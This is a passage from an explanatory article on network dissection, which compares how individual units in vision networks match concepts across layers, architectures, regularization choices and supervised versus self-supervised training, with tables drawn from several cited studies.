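The project's website has lists of every unit's best label and IoU. In the conv3 list from MIT CSAIL, apparently for an AlexNet trained on Places205, 101 of the 384 units are detectors, and they cover 38 concepts. Sorting this list and the MIT CSAIL list for conv5, described earlier, by category allows a comparison with the human counts:

| Type | conv3, people | conv3, IoU | conv5, people | conv5, IoU |
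|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 109 | 31 | 114 | 53 |
| Texture | 64 | 57 | 23 | 35 |
| Color | 44 | 3 | 12 | 1 |
| Part | 13 | 7 | 16 | 3 |
| Scene | 15 | 3 | 21 | 8 |
| Material | 2 | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| Total | 247 | 101 | 194 | 102 |

Both methods show objects gaining on textures in later layers, but they differ on where objects become more common. People labelled more conv3 units as objects than as textures, while IoU labelled almost twice as many as textures as it did objects. The methods differ even more on colors, with 44 units labelled by people and 3 by IoU, probably because the small masks make it hard for a color to reach the IoU cut-off.

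The comparison is rough. The people and the program may have labelled different copies of the network, and the addresses of the two lists suggest that the conv3 snapshot was taken earlier in training than the conv5 one.

The kinds of objects detected also change between conv3 and conv5. Of the 31 object detectors in conv3, 26 are for grass, trees, sky, roads, water, sea, mountains or plants, including nine for grass. A unit could recognize most of these from the color and texture of a small patch, without information about shape. The conv5 detectors cover 32 different objects, including cars, houses, pool tables and waterfalls, compared with 11 in conv3. Some concepts appear in both layers but match better in conv5. For example, the best wheel unit has an IoU of 0.05 in conv3 and 0.13 in conv5.

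### How much of the pattern comes from Broden

Broden has few labels for the patterns that early layers respond to. The MIT CSAIL list for conv1 of an AlexNet trained on ImageNet has only 13 detectors among 96 units: six for textures, six for colors and one for sky. The sky unit probably responds to smooth, pale blue patches, since it can't detect much else.

Of the 83 units below the cut-off, 75 have a texture as their best label, most often "chequered" (19 units) or "striped" (13). Many of them are probably edge filters. Broden has no label for edges, so the closest match for a unit that detects vertical edges may be a texture with many vertical edges. The unit would also be active on door frames and table legs, which lowers its IoU. A low IoU in conv1 is therefore poor evidence that a unit has no clear meaning.

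The set of labels in Broden also limits the number of unique detectors more in early layers. It includes 47 textures and 11 colors, so a layer that responded only to colors and textures could have at most 58 unique detectors, fewer than the 64 in conv5. Part of the increase in unique detectors with depth therefore comes from how many labels Broden has for each type of concept.

A unit can also end up in the wrong category when Broden has no label for the concept it detects. People described one conv4 unit as "horizontal lines", but network dissection labelled it "crosswalk". Broden classes crosswalks as parts, so a unit that may respond to a simple pattern is counted as a part detector. If this happened often, the middle layers would seem more advanced than they are.

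The method may also make the opposite mistake. People labelled another conv4 unit in the same network "windows", but the method labelled it "chequered", so a possible object detector was counted as a texture detector. Two examples can't show which mistake is more common, but the conv3 figures suggest that the method undercounts objects overall, since it found 31 object detectors where people found 109.

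Broden's labels can't explain the whole progression, because it also appears in the counts from the 2014 workers, who wrote their descriptions freely. But people may find it easier to name a lamp than a particular curve, which would also make later layers seem more interpretable.

### All 13 convolutional layers of VGG-16

Zhou and colleagues found that the higher layers of VGG-16, GoogLeNet and ResNet-152 also have more object and scene detectors. In 2020, Bau and colleagues dissected all 13 convolutional layers of a VGG-16 trained on Places365. The network assigns 53.3% of new photographs to the correct one of 365 scene categories.

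The layers form five groups, so conv5_1 is the first layer of the fifth group and conv5_3 is the last convolutional layer in the network. Bau and colleagues scored the units by IoU against the masks from their segmentation network, with the usual cut-off of 0.04. The figures below count different concepts, whereas the AlexNet tables above count units:

| Type | conv5_1 | conv5_3 |
|---|---|---|
| Object classes | 28 | 51 |
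| Parts | 25 | 22 |
| Materials | 9 | 12 |
| Colors | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 70 | 93 |

Most object detectors appear in the last few layers, and conv5_3 matches more object classes than any other layer. Matches to parts peak two layers earlier, at conv5_1.

These two layers both have 512 units and 14×14 activation maps, so differences in width or resolution cannot explain why the number of object classes nearly doubles between them.

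The peak in parts is much less convincing, as it depends on a difference of three concepts. The 2020 vocabulary also counts artificial halves of objects, such as the top half of a chair, as parts. A unit could therefore change from a part detector to an object detector just by activating over slightly more of the chair. In the human counts for AlexNet, the count for parts hardly changes between conv4 and conv5.

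The VGG-16 results also can't show whether textures decline with depth, because the segmentation network has no texture labels.

### The airplane unit

Unit 150 of this VGG-16 is the airplane unit mentioned at the start. Five of the scene categories involve aviation: airfield, airport terminal, hangar, landing deck and runway. None of them is a label for airplanes, and photographs in these categories don't always contain one, since a runway, for example, can be empty. Even so, more than one unit in conv5_3 matches the airplane concept.

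On the Places365 validation photographs, unit 150 has an IoU of 9.0% with the segmentation network's airplane masks. Airplanes are rare in this collection, which limits the IoU a unit can reach. The five aviation categories supply 500 of the 36,500 images. If airplanes filled a fifth of each of those 500 images and appeared nowhere else, they would cover about 0.27% of all pixels. The unit's mask covers 1% of all pixels by design, so even a perfect airplane detector would have an IoU of only about 27%.

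The separate test used ImageNet, whose images and classes don't overlap with Places365. Two of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are airplanes, "airliner" and "warplane". The threshold on the unit's highest value was 23.4. The 85.6% is a balanced accuracy, the average of the share of airplanes above the threshold and the share of other objects below it.

The result is strong evidence that the unit learned something general about airplanes. But the test used whole photographs, so the unit may respond partly to typical backgrounds such as open sky.

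Balanced accuracy also gives airplanes the same weight as all other objects combined. Suppose both rates were 85.6% and the unit were tested on one photograph from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, two of which are airplanes. On average, about 1.7 of the two airplane photographs would exceed the threshold, along with about 144 of the other 998, so only around 1% of the photographs above the threshold would show an airplane. Rarity has the same effect in the monarch butterfly example. The airplane unit separates airplanes from other things well on average, but it would be a bad tool for finding airplanes in a large collection. Gale and colleagues compared several such measures of selectivity on AlexNet's units and found that their estimates differed greatly.

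### Why objects come late

The simplest explanation is that later units receive input from more of the image. In the 2014 scene network, the measured receptive field grew from about 18 pixels after the first layer to 72 after the fifth. Receptive field size limits what a unit can recognize, because an 11-pixel patch is too small to identify a bed. In VGG-16, the theoretical receptive field grows from 132 pixels at conv5_1 to 196 at conv5_3, so the growth in object classes there also coincides with a larger receptive field.

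With a larger receptive field, a layer can contain information about objects, but the field's size doesn't explain why single units match them. Each axis of the rotated conv5 layer depends on as much of the image as the original units do, yet the rotated layer had 80% fewer unique detectors.

Zhou and colleagues favor composition as the explanation for this order. Each layer combines the outputs of the one before, so deeper layers should be able to represent more complex things. For example, a layer could detect cars by combining units for wheels and windows from the layer before. The shift in AlexNet from grass and sky to cars and houses fits this account, but the counts show only the order in which concepts appear. To show that the car unit combines the outputs of wheel units, researchers would have to trace the weights between them.

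Composition also can't explain which concepts a network learns. Bau and colleagues dissected AlexNets trained on tasks that need no human labels, such as coloring gray photographs, and found many texture detectors in conv5 but relatively few object detectors. These networks have the same number of convolutional layers and similar receptive fields, so the training task must matter. This suggests that object detectors may appear in late layers because those layers are close to the output, where information about beds and airplanes is directly useful for choosing a scene category.

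An image generator is a useful check on this idea because it outputs a picture instead of a category. Bau and colleagues dissected a generative adversarial network (GAN) with 15 convolutional layers that turns a list of random numbers into a picture of a kitchen. Layer5, well before the output, matched the most objects and parts. It had 19 units for objects, 41 for parts, six for colors and one for a material.

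So being close to the output doesn't always produce object units. The last layers of a generator determine the color of each pixel, and units for ovens are more useful in earlier layers, where the layout of the room is determined. The GAN result is also evidence against a simple version of the composition argument, in which units match more complex concepts the more layers come before them.

Units may also match objects best when each position in the activation map stands for a fairly large patch of the scene. Neighboring positions in the GAN's layer5 are 16 pixels apart in the generated image, the same spacing as in the last convolutional layers of AlexNet and VGG-16. But three networks are too few to rule out coincidence, and depth, receptive field and map size usually change together. To separate them, one could give an early layer much wider filters, without adding layers before it, and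 see whether object detectors appear there.

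## Training data, architecture, width and regularization

Bau and colleagues compared networks at the last convolutional layer, where object detectors are most common in classifiers. They kept Broden, the mask size and the 0.04 cut-off the same, and counted unique detectors. Some comparisons changed only one thing about the network, but others changed several at once, and in those cases the count can't show which change mattered.

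### Training data

Bau and colleagues compared training sets by holding the architecture fixed. AlexNet, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet each had versions trained on ImageNet, Places205 and Places365. The scene-trained Places versions had more unique detectors than the ImageNet versions. On their project page, they rank Places365 first, Places205 second and ImageNet last.

Neither the amount of data nor the number of classes explains this order. Places365 comes first with a third fewer images than Places205, and ImageNet comes last despite having 1,000 classes. Bau and colleagues return to the idea from 2014 that a scene consists of several objects, so a scene classifier benefits from detecting many kinds of them. This could also explain why Places365 ranks above Places205, because telling 365 kinds of scene apart may require detecting more kinds of object than telling 205 apart.

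Some of the gap probably comes from Broden. Broden has a single label for dogs, so the 15 dog units of the 2014 ImageNet network would add only one unique detector, while 15 units for different pieces of furniture could add 15. Broden also takes most of its objects, and all 468 of its scene labels, from the kind of photographs that Places contains. But people who described units in their own words in 2014 also found more than twice as many object detectors in the scene network as in the ImageNet network, so Broden's vocabulary is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

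### Architecture

For architectures, the training set stayed fixed and the whole design of the network changed. Zhou and colleagues give the order as ResNet, DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet, AlexNet, and suggest that deeper architectures are more interpretable. The five networks also differ in other ways:

| Rank by unique detectors | Layers | Units in the layer examined | Pixels between map positions | Batch normalization |
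|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. ResNet-152 | 152 | 2,048 | 32 | yes |
| 2. DenseNet-161 | 161 | 2,208 | 32 | yes |
| 3. VGG-16 | 16 | 512 | 16 | no |
| 4. GoogLeNet | 22 | 1,024 | 32 | no |
| 5. AlexNet | 8 | 256 | 16 | no |

Neither depth nor width alone explains this order. GoogLeNet is deeper and wider than VGG-16 but ranks below it, as does DenseNet-161 relative to ResNet-152. The top two networks are much deeper and wider than the rest, but they are also the only ones with batch normalization and skip connections. Five networks are too few to tell how much each of these differences contributes.

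The units also differ between architectures. A VGG-16 unit is the output of one filter, while a ResNet-152 unit is a sum over several blocks. DenseNet-161 collects the outputs of all the layers in its final block, so some of its 2,208 units come from well before the end of the network. If those earlier units match fewer objects, they would lower DenseNet's count regardless of how well its deepest units match concepts.

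Dividing the number of different objects by the number of units puts VGG-16 first instead, but this ratio penalizes wide layers. To match AlexNet's ratio of 40 objects to 256 units, ResNet-152 would have to detect 320 different objects, more than half of the object classes in Broden.

Another way to compare networks is to look at how well their best units match the same concept. The project page shows this for five objects, in networks trained on Places365:

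| Object | Best IoU in ResNet-152 | Best IoU in GoogLeNet | Best IoU in VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| House | 0.142 | 0.137 | 0.070 |
| Dog | 0.216 | 0.203 | 0.205 |
| Train | 0.293 | 0.145 | 0.126 |
| Plant | 0.126 | 0.139 | 0.086 |
| Airplane | 0.172 | 0.164 | 0.150 |

ResNet-152 has the best-matching unit for every object except plants, but it also has the most units and so the most chances of a good match. GoogLeNet's best unit matches better than VGG-16's for four of the five objects, even though VGG-16 has more unique detectors. These are only selected examples, but they suggest that a network can cover more concepts without matching each one better.

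In ResNet-152, Zhou and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.08 between the number of detectors for each object and those detectors' average IoU, so having many detectors for an object doesn't mean that they are good ones.

### Width

Bau and colleagues also varied the width of AlexNet. They removed its fully connected layers, tripled conv5 from 256 units to 768, and followed conv5 with global average pooling, which replaces each unit's activation map with its average value. A single fully connected layer then turned the 768 averages into scores for the scene categories.

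After training on Places365, this network was about 0.5 percentage points less accurate than the standard AlexNet but had many more detectors and many more unique detectors. Zhou and colleagues later tripled conv2, conv3 and conv4 as well. That version was about 0.5 points more accurate than the standard network and had more unique detectors throughout its convolutional layers.

The wider network also replaced the standard AlexNet's fully connected layers with average pooling. Fully connected layers can combine conv5 units in complicated ways to score each category. With average pooling, each score is a weighted sum of the unit averages, so a unit that responds to one useful object can raise the right score directly. This might encourage detectors at any width. A network with the same pooling but only 256 conv5 units would show how many of the new detectors came from width.

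The next step was a cleaner comparison. Bau and colleagues widened conv5 again, to 1,024 and then 2,048 units, and the number of unique detectors did not increase significantly. They offer two explanations:

- AlexNet may have a limited capacity to separate concepts from one another, however many units it has.
- Only a limited number of separate concepts may be useful for classifying scenes.

Testing a better network with the same width and training data could distinguish between these explanations. The better network should have more unique detectors if AlexNet's capacity is the limit, and about the same number if the task is. ResNet-152 is a good candidate because its last layer also has 2,048 units and one version was trained on Places365.

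The measure could also cause a plateau, since the extra units may respond to things Broden doesn't label, or to narrower types of a concept the layer already covers. A person could check this by looking at the extra units.

### Random starting weights and dropout

In the next experiments, the architecture and the training set both stayed fixed. Bau and colleagues trained several versions of AlexNet on Places205, with one change to the training in each:

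| Version | Change | Accuracy | Effect on conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three repeats | new random starting weights | 50.0% | similar number of detectors |
| No dropout | no dropout in the fully connected layers | 49.2% | more texture detectors, fewer object detectors |
| Batch normalization | added at every convolutional layer | 50.5% | far fewer detectors |

Since the three repeats came out so alike, a large gap between two networks is unlikely to be due to their starting weights.

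A difference of three concepts between two networks means little, because the count for a single network can change that much during training. The conv5 list from MIT CSAIL, based on a snapshot after about 1.2 million training steps, has 102 detectors for 64 concepts. By about 2.4 million steps, the same network had 99 detectors for 61 concepts, according to *99/256 units covering 61 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04*, another page on the project's website.

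Dropout is a regularization method, meaning it helps prevent a network from fitting its training images too closely. At each training step, it sets a random selection of a layer's values to zero, typically half of them, so the next layer can't depend on any single value. AlexNet normally uses it in the first two fully connected layers.

Bau and colleagues don't explain why removing dropout produced more texture detectors and fewer object detectors. Overfitting is one possible reason, since a network that can memorize its training photographs from small details may depend less on units that respond to whole objects.

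Whether dropout helps depends on where in the network it is applied. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) kept the usual dropout and added more in conv5 itself, switching off a random half of its units for each batch of images. Accuracy fell by 2%, and network dissection found far fewer interpretable units in conv5.

This makes sense if dropout discourages the network from relying on individual units in the layer where it acts. If the only bed unit in conv5 is off half the time, the network does better by spreading information about beds over many units. Dropout in a later layer would not have this effect on conv5. The 2018 experiments support this explanation. With dropout in conv5, removing any single conv5 unit did much less damage to the scene category that depended on it most. Single units in conv4, which had no dropout,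 became more important.

### Batch normalization

Batch normalization rescales each unit's values during training. If a unit's values over a batch of images have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, each value $a$ becomes

$$\hat{a} = \gamma\,\frac{a - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

where the network learns $\gamma$ and $\beta$ for each unit. This speeds up training and makes very deep networks practical.

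The version of AlexNet with batch normalization was the most accurate in the table and had the fewest detectors. Bau and colleagues take this as a warning against judging a network's internal values by accuracy alone. They conjecture that batch normalization "whitens" the values and smooths out differences in scale, which lets the network rotate its axes easily during training. The effect would then resemble that of their rotation experiment.

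As a small example of what this could mean, suppose two units each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.6. Rotating their axes by 45 degrees gives one new unit with a variance of (1 + 1 + 1.2)/2 = 1.6 and another with a variance of (1 + 1 − 1.2)/2 = 0.4. Without batch normalization, the second unit's signal is weaker, and the next layer has to learn larger weights for it. With batch normalization, both variances return to 1 automatically, so the network can drift toward rotated axes more easily.

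But rescaling removes only one obstacle to rotating the axes, since ReLU still acts on each unit separately. The conjecture also explains why training could rotate the axes away from concepts, but not why it would.

A network with batch normalization can still have hundreds of detectors. ResNet-152 and DenseNet-161 both use it, and they have the most unique detectors of the architectures ranked. This seems to count against the conjecture, but both networks are also much deeper than AlexNet and have about eight times as many units. They could have many detectors despite batch normalization, and might have even more without it.

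The AlexNet comparison changes only batch normalization, so it is better evidence about its effect, but it covers a single small architecture. In the 2018 study, Zhou and colleagues found a related effect when they added batch normalization to all five convolutional layers of the same architecture. Accuracy was similar, but individual units in every layer carried less information about particular scene categories. This fits the idea that information became more spread out, though it doesn't show that a rotation was responsible.

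Searching the normalized layer for a rotation that restores the missing detectors would be one way to test the conjecture. Such a rotation should exist if training only rotated the axes. If there isn't one, batch normalization must have changed what the layer represents.

### Removing ReLU from a ResNet

A later experiment makes it unlikely that batch normalization leaves the axes in arbitrary directions. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown and colleagues, 2022) repeated the rotation test on an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, which uses batch normalization throughout. The share of interpretable units fell as the rotation grew. A random rotation would have made little difference if the network's concepts already lay in arbitrary directions.

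They then trained a ResNet-50 without the ReLU that normally follows the addition at the end of each block. It classified 76.1% of ImageNet images correctly, about the same as a standard ResNet-50. But it had far fewer units that matched a concept, and rotating the axes no longer reduced their number.

Godfrey and colleagues also tested ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network with no activation function at that point in the block. Rotation increased its number of interpretable units. They also found an increase for a convolutional layer inside the blocks of the modified ResNet-50.

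These results suggest that a ReLU directly before the layer under study greatly increases the alignment between concepts and units. The two ResNets provide stronger evidence than ConvNeXt because they have the same depth, width and training images. However, the standard ResNet was pretrained, while Godfrey and colleagues trained the modified one with their own recipe, so some of the difference could come from training.

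This also complicates the ranking of architectures, because a network's count can depend on whether an activation function comes just before the examined layer. A transformer dissected at its residual stream, which has no activation function, could have a low count even if its concepts are easy to find along other directions.

### Larger and newer models

Since 2017, vision models have grown much larger and researchers have trained them on far more images. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) asked whether this made individual units easier for people to understand. They tested nine models, from GoogLeNet with 6.8 million weights to a ConvNeXt with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million ImageNet images and others on 400 million captioned images.

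The researchers tested each unit with human participants, without using a list of concepts. Participants saw nine images that activated the unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new images would activate it more. Guessing would give a score of 50%. The researchers collected more than 130,000 responses on 767 units, drawn from many layers of each model.

With real photographs as examples, all nine models scored about 80%. No model was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and the newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, scored slightly lower. Most of the differences were too small to be statistically significant. The models' accuracy on ImageNet varied much more, from about 60% to 85%, and was not clearly related to these scores.

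This result is compatible with the 2017 ranking, in which ResNet-152 was far ahead of AlexNet. That ranking counted the unique detectors in a whole layer, while Zimmermann and colleagues measured how understandable the average unit is. A wider network can cover many more concepts even if each unit is about as interpretable as before. In the earlier counts for networks trained on Places, 38% of ResNet-152's units were object detectors, against 32% of AlexNet's.

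Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that very large training sets may make later layers more interpretable and early layers less so, which an average over the whole model would hide. In the two models trained on captioned images, later layers were clearly more interpretable than early ones. The same architectures showed much weaker trends after training on ImageNet.

The 80% score also depends on an easy test, in which the two new images were the ones that activated the unit most and least in all of ImageNet. When the researchers repeated the test on two of the models with less extreme images, starting at the 99th percentile of the unit's activations, scores dropped sharply. Network dissection's labels have a similar limitation because they describe only a unit's highest activations.

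Human tests are too expensive to run on every unit. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing the roughly 7,000 units of GoogLeNet would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) replaced the human participants with a program that measures how similar the images look. Its scores correlate well with the human ones. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, summarize the 2024 study as finding that the differences between models came mainly from a minority of units that were very hard to interpret.

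Colin and colleagues also found a flaw in the 2023 test. They replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the unit's range, which reveal almost nothing about what the unit detects. Participants should then have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% on ResNet-50 and 53.6% on a vision transformer, because they could still rule out one of the new images by its resemblance to the weakly activating examples. In the original study, participants had scored 83% on ResNet-50 and 80% on the transformer. The transformer's score is therefore about 26 points above its new baseline, compared with 23 for ResNet-50.

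This weakens the evidence that newer designs are worse, but it doesn't show that scale helps. For their own study, Colin and colleagues used a task without this shortcut. Participants saw examples of what activates a feature and then clicked on the place in a new image where they expected it to be active. On a scale where chance is 50, the median scores were:

| Vision transformer | Training | Score |
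|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | category labels | 86 |
| ViT-S (smaller) | category labels | 80.3 |
| CLIP | images with text | 79.7 |
| DINOv3 | images alone | 79.6 |
| SigLIP | images with text | 71.4 |
| DINOv2 | images alone | 71 |

The four models at the bottom are foundation models, which serve as a starting point for many different tasks. All of them scored below ViT-B, which is the same size, and they also did worse when people described the features in words.

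Colin and colleagues studied features learned by sparse autoencoders rather than individual units. These small networks learn more directions than the layer has units, with only a few active at once. The study therefore can't show whether the units of these models match concepts. But it suggests that the gap isn't simply a result of measuring along the wrong directions, since the autoencoders could learn better ones.

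The choice of features may have favored the models trained on labels. Colin and colleagues selected the features that mattered most for classifying ImageNet photographs, which is close to what those models learned to do. A foundation model may have clearer features for other kinds of images.

Feature concentration was the best predictor of a model's score. Models whose features were active in small, well-defined regions scored higher, with a correlation of 0.91, but with only six models, this could reflect some other difference between them. In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues looked for a similar pattern among individual units and found no reliable one. Colin and colleagues point to DINOv3, whose training explicitly encourages local features and which scored almost nine points higher than DINOv2, though the two also differ in other ways. Training the same model with and without that part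 of the objective would be a better test.

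## Self-supervised and supervised networks compared

Most of the networks described so far learned from labels that people supplied, such as "kitchen" or "airliner". In self-supervised training, the correct answers come from the data itself. Bau and colleagues dissected ten self-supervised networks in 2017, and Zhou and colleagues added two more in the journal version. They wanted to know how the training task affects which concepts the units match.

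Three of the tasks give a good idea of how this works:

- **Coloring.** The network receives a gray photograph and predicts the missing colors. A program makes the gray version from a color original, so it has the right answer for every pixel.
- **Puzzles.** A program cuts a photograph into nine tiles and shuffles them, and the network has to work out the original arrangement.
- **Sound.** The network receives one frame of a video and predicts what the soundtrack is like at that moment.

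Three of the other nine tasks also had the network predict something from parts of an image: the relative position of two patches, the contents of a missing region, or some of the color channels. The remaining six used video or camera movement, and included putting frames in order, tracking patches and estimating how the camera had moved. Eleven of the twelve networks used AlexNet or a close variant, and the one that learned from patterns tracked through videos used VGG.

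### Many textures, few objects

In conv5, the self-supervised networks had many texture detectors but relatively few object detectors. AlexNet trained on Places365 labels had the largest number of unique detectors. Bau and colleagues concluded that a self-supervised task is much weaker than a large labelled dataset at producing interpretable units.

Even the texture detectors deserve some caution, because textures were the labels that people rejected most often in conv5 of a scene-trained AlexNet.

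Some self-supervised networks had object and part detectors. The sound network had units for people and cars, and the puzzle network had units for people's heads. The coloring network had head units too, but almost no color detectors.

Bau and colleagues suggest that units represent the concepts a network needs for its task. People and cars make characteristic sounds, so detecting them helps to predict a soundtrack. A network that solves puzzles has to fit the parts of objects together. Texture may be enough for coloring, since a network that recognizes the texture of grass can predict green without representing lawns.

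The coloring network is weaker evidence for this idea than it seems, because its input is gray. A red car and a green car of the same brightness give it identical inputs. It lacks color detectors at least partly because its input contains no color, whatever its task requires. A supervised AlexNet also has few color detectors in conv5, perhaps partly because the masks are so small.

The explanations for the other networks came after the results, and it would be easy to find a reason for almost any unit. Heads help with puzzles because they go above bodies, but they could equally help with coloring because skin has a limited range of colors. A better test would be to predict a network's units before looking at them. For example, one could list objects that are equally common in the videos, some noisy and some silent, and check whether the sound network has more units for the noisy ones.

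### Other explanations for the gap

The training images differed between tasks, and that alone could give a network trained on video frames different units from one trained on Places. But the coloring and puzzle networks both learned from ImageNet photographs without the labels, so the choice of photographs can't explain why they had fewer object detectors than an AlexNet trained on the same collection with labels.

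The choice of layer could matter more. Bau and colleagues tested all these networks at conv5, but a coloring network has to produce an image, so most of its object detectors may be in an earlier layer, as in the kitchen generator.

It is also possible that the self-supervised networks had learned less of everything. On new datasets, classifiers built on their conv5 values were much less accurate than those built on supervised networks. If the self-supervised methods were weak, the lack of object detectors would be little evidence about training without labels in general, and better methods should produce more detectors.

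Bau and colleagues had already reported one hint of this in 2017. A network trained to generate videos, also without labels, had a unit that detected people.

### Training on captions

Captions are a different kind of supervision from category labels, because people write them freely instead of choosing from a fixed list. Zhou and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a smaller version of ResNet-152, from scratch on captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with five captions each. The ResNet-18 turned each photograph into a list of numbers, which a second network, an LSTM, used to write a sentence one word at a time.

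The last convolutional layer of the ResNet-18 developed many object detectors. This fits the idea that what units detect depends on the training task, since a caption usually mentions the main objects in a photograph. Like the scene labels, the captions did not mark where the objects were.

However, the captioning network also differed from the self-supervised ones in its architecture and training photographs. It was a ResNet-18, which is newer than AlexNet and had 512 units in the layer tested, twice as many as AlexNet. Its training photographs often showed several objects together. Training another ResNet-18 to color the same photographs would show how much the captions contributed.

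### Detector counts and transfer accuracy

Researchers often reuse a trained network for a new task by feeding its units' outputs into a simple classifier. Bau and colleagues asked whether networks with more object detectors are better for this. They trained a linear classifier on the outputs of each network's last convolutional layer to recognize 40 kinds of human action. Zhou and colleagues repeated the test with two scene datasets (67 indoor categories and 397 general ones) and one object dataset (256 categories).

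On all four datasets, networks with more unique object detectors tended to be more accurate. Bau and colleagues suggest that training tasks that produce more detectors may also make a network's features more useful.

But the networks formed two separate clusters. The supervised networks had more detectors and higher accuracy, while the self-supervised ones had fewer detectors and lower accuracy. Two clusters can produce a strong correlation even if detectors and accuracy are unrelated within each one. The figures below are invented to show this:

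| Training | Unique object detectors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Self-supervised | 5 | 30% |
| Self-supervised | 5 | 40% |
| Self-supervised | 15 | 30% |
| Self-supervised | 15 | 40% |
| Supervised | 45 | 60% |
| Supervised | 45 | 70% |
| Supervised | 55 | 60% |
| Supervised | 55 | 70% |

The correlation between the number of detectors and accuracy is exactly zero within both the supervised and self-supervised groups, but 0.92 across all eight networks. Data like this could show that supervised networks have more detectors and higher accuracy, but not that extra detectors improve accuracy.

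The supervised and self-supervised networks also differed in architecture. The supervised group included much larger networks such as ResNet-152, while almost all the self-supervised networks were versions of AlexNet. Greater depth and width could raise both the number of detectors and the accuracy.

Among the supervised networks, more unique object detectors did not always mean higher accuracy. On the action dataset, the most accurate network was the ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet, which had fewer of these detectors than the ResNet-152 trained on Places365. In general, Places networks did better on scenes and ImageNet networks did better on objects. Bau and colleagues suggest that accuracy also depends on how well a network's concepts suit the new task.

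The rotation experiment gives a stronger reason to doubt a causal link. A linear classifier, like AlexNet's later layers, can compensate for a rotated layer by rotating its weights in the same way. The rotated weights have the same length, so the usual penalty on large weights doesn't change. A classifier trained on the rotated layer should therefore be just as accurate, even though the layer has far fewer unique detectors. So the values' usefulness to a linear classifier doesn't depend on having concepts on single units. More likely, a network that has learned a lot about objects tends to have both useful values and many detectors.

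### Networks from 2020 onward

The networks in the original comparison date from about 2015 to 2017, and their results don't extend to self-supervised training in general. Later networks trained without labels have many units that match concepts, in one case more than a supervised network with the same architecture. Whether supervised networks still have an advantage depends on what researchers measure.

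In the newest comparison, the 2026 study described earlier, Colin and colleagues found that people understood the features of the supervised model ViT-B better than those of any of the four foundation models. Two of these had learned from images alone and two from images with text, so a lack of language can't fully explain the difference.

People also agreed less about what the foundation models' features represented than about what ViT-B's did. A program scored the similarity of different participants' descriptions of the same feature at 0.52 for ViT-B and between 0.43 and 0.46 for the four foundation models. Participants agreed least about DINOv2's features but were most confident about them, rating their certainty at 3.68 out of 5. Evidently, people can find a feature clear and still disagree about what it represents.

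The size of the gap is less certain. The researchers had scored participants' clicks against heat maps of where each feature was active. They then scored the same clicks again using heat maps from another method:

| Model | Training | Original heat maps | Alternative heat maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | labels | 86.0 | 73.8 |
| ViT-S (smaller) | labels | 80.3 | 69.2 |
| CLIP | images with text | 79.7 | 72.2 |
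| DINOv3 | images alone | 79.6 | 72.4 |
| SigLIP | images with text | 71.4 | 57.8 |
| DINOv2 | images alone | 71.0 | 64.9 |

With the alternative maps, ViT-B's lead over DINOv3 shrinks from 6.4 to 1.4 points, and both DINOv3 and CLIP move ahead of ViT-S. The evidence that DINOv2 and SigLIP score lower than the supervised networks is therefore much stronger than it is for DINOv3 and CLIP.

These scores are for sparse autoencoder features. For single units, Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026), in *LINE*, found almost no difference between DINOv3 and a supervised ViT-B. DINO networks learn by self-distillation, in which one copy of the network learns to match the output of a slowly changing second copy on different views of the same image. The researchers labelled 100 units in each network, generated images of each label, and checked whether these activated the unit more than control images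 did. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect:

| Labelling method | DINOv3, no labels | ViT-B, ImageNet labels | ResNet-50, ImageNet labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| LINE | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| INVERT | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |

For all three labelling methods, the supervised ResNet-50 differs more from the supervised transformer than the transformer does from DINOv3. In this test, architecture seems to matter more than whether a network was trained with labels. A unit with a good score for one concept may also respond to others. For example, a unit that responds to both butterflies and kites can still respond more to butterflies than to the control images.

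Neither study tested a network trained only to fill in hidden parts of an image, now a common form of self-supervised training. The closest dissected network is the early one that predicted a missing region. DINOv2 and DINOv3 include a similar task, but only as one part of their training.

### Units and features in caption-trained networks

CLIP networks learn to match images with their captions, using hundreds of millions of pairs from the web. In *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, Bu and Gandelsman (2025) studied units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-based CLIP network. They found that unit 624 was most active on butterflies, and the words closest to its effect on the output were "wings", "butterfly" and "kite".

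Other units were harder to name. The images with the largest contributions from unit 2384 showed routers, but its closest words included "kobe" and "redmond". Bu and Gandelsman also described each unit's effect on the output with a single direction, as if the unit always contributed the same meaning and only the amount varied. This lowered ImageNet accuracy from 70.7% to 66.9%, and using four directions per unit brought it back to 70.0%. A single label therefore leaves out part of what many of these units contribute.

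The concepts a network learns also seem to depend on its training task. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compared CLIP with DINOv2 and found CLIP features for country-specific patterns, such as landmarks and sporting events, and others that recognized the same thing in different artistic styles. It attributes these features to training with language. This is plausible, since captions often name a place and use the same word for a photograph and a drawing. But CLIP and DINOv2 also learned from different images, so language may not be the only cause.

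Unit labels may miss much of what these transformers represent. In a blind comparison, *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) found that people rated autoencoder features easier to interpret than raw units at every layer.

Earlier human tests of single units found that training on captioned images had little effect. In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues tested two versions each of ResNet-50 and ViT-B, one trained on ImageNet labels and the other on captioned images. The two versions of each architecture scored similarly, although a flaw later found in the test makes small differences hard to interpret.

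### Groups of images instead of units

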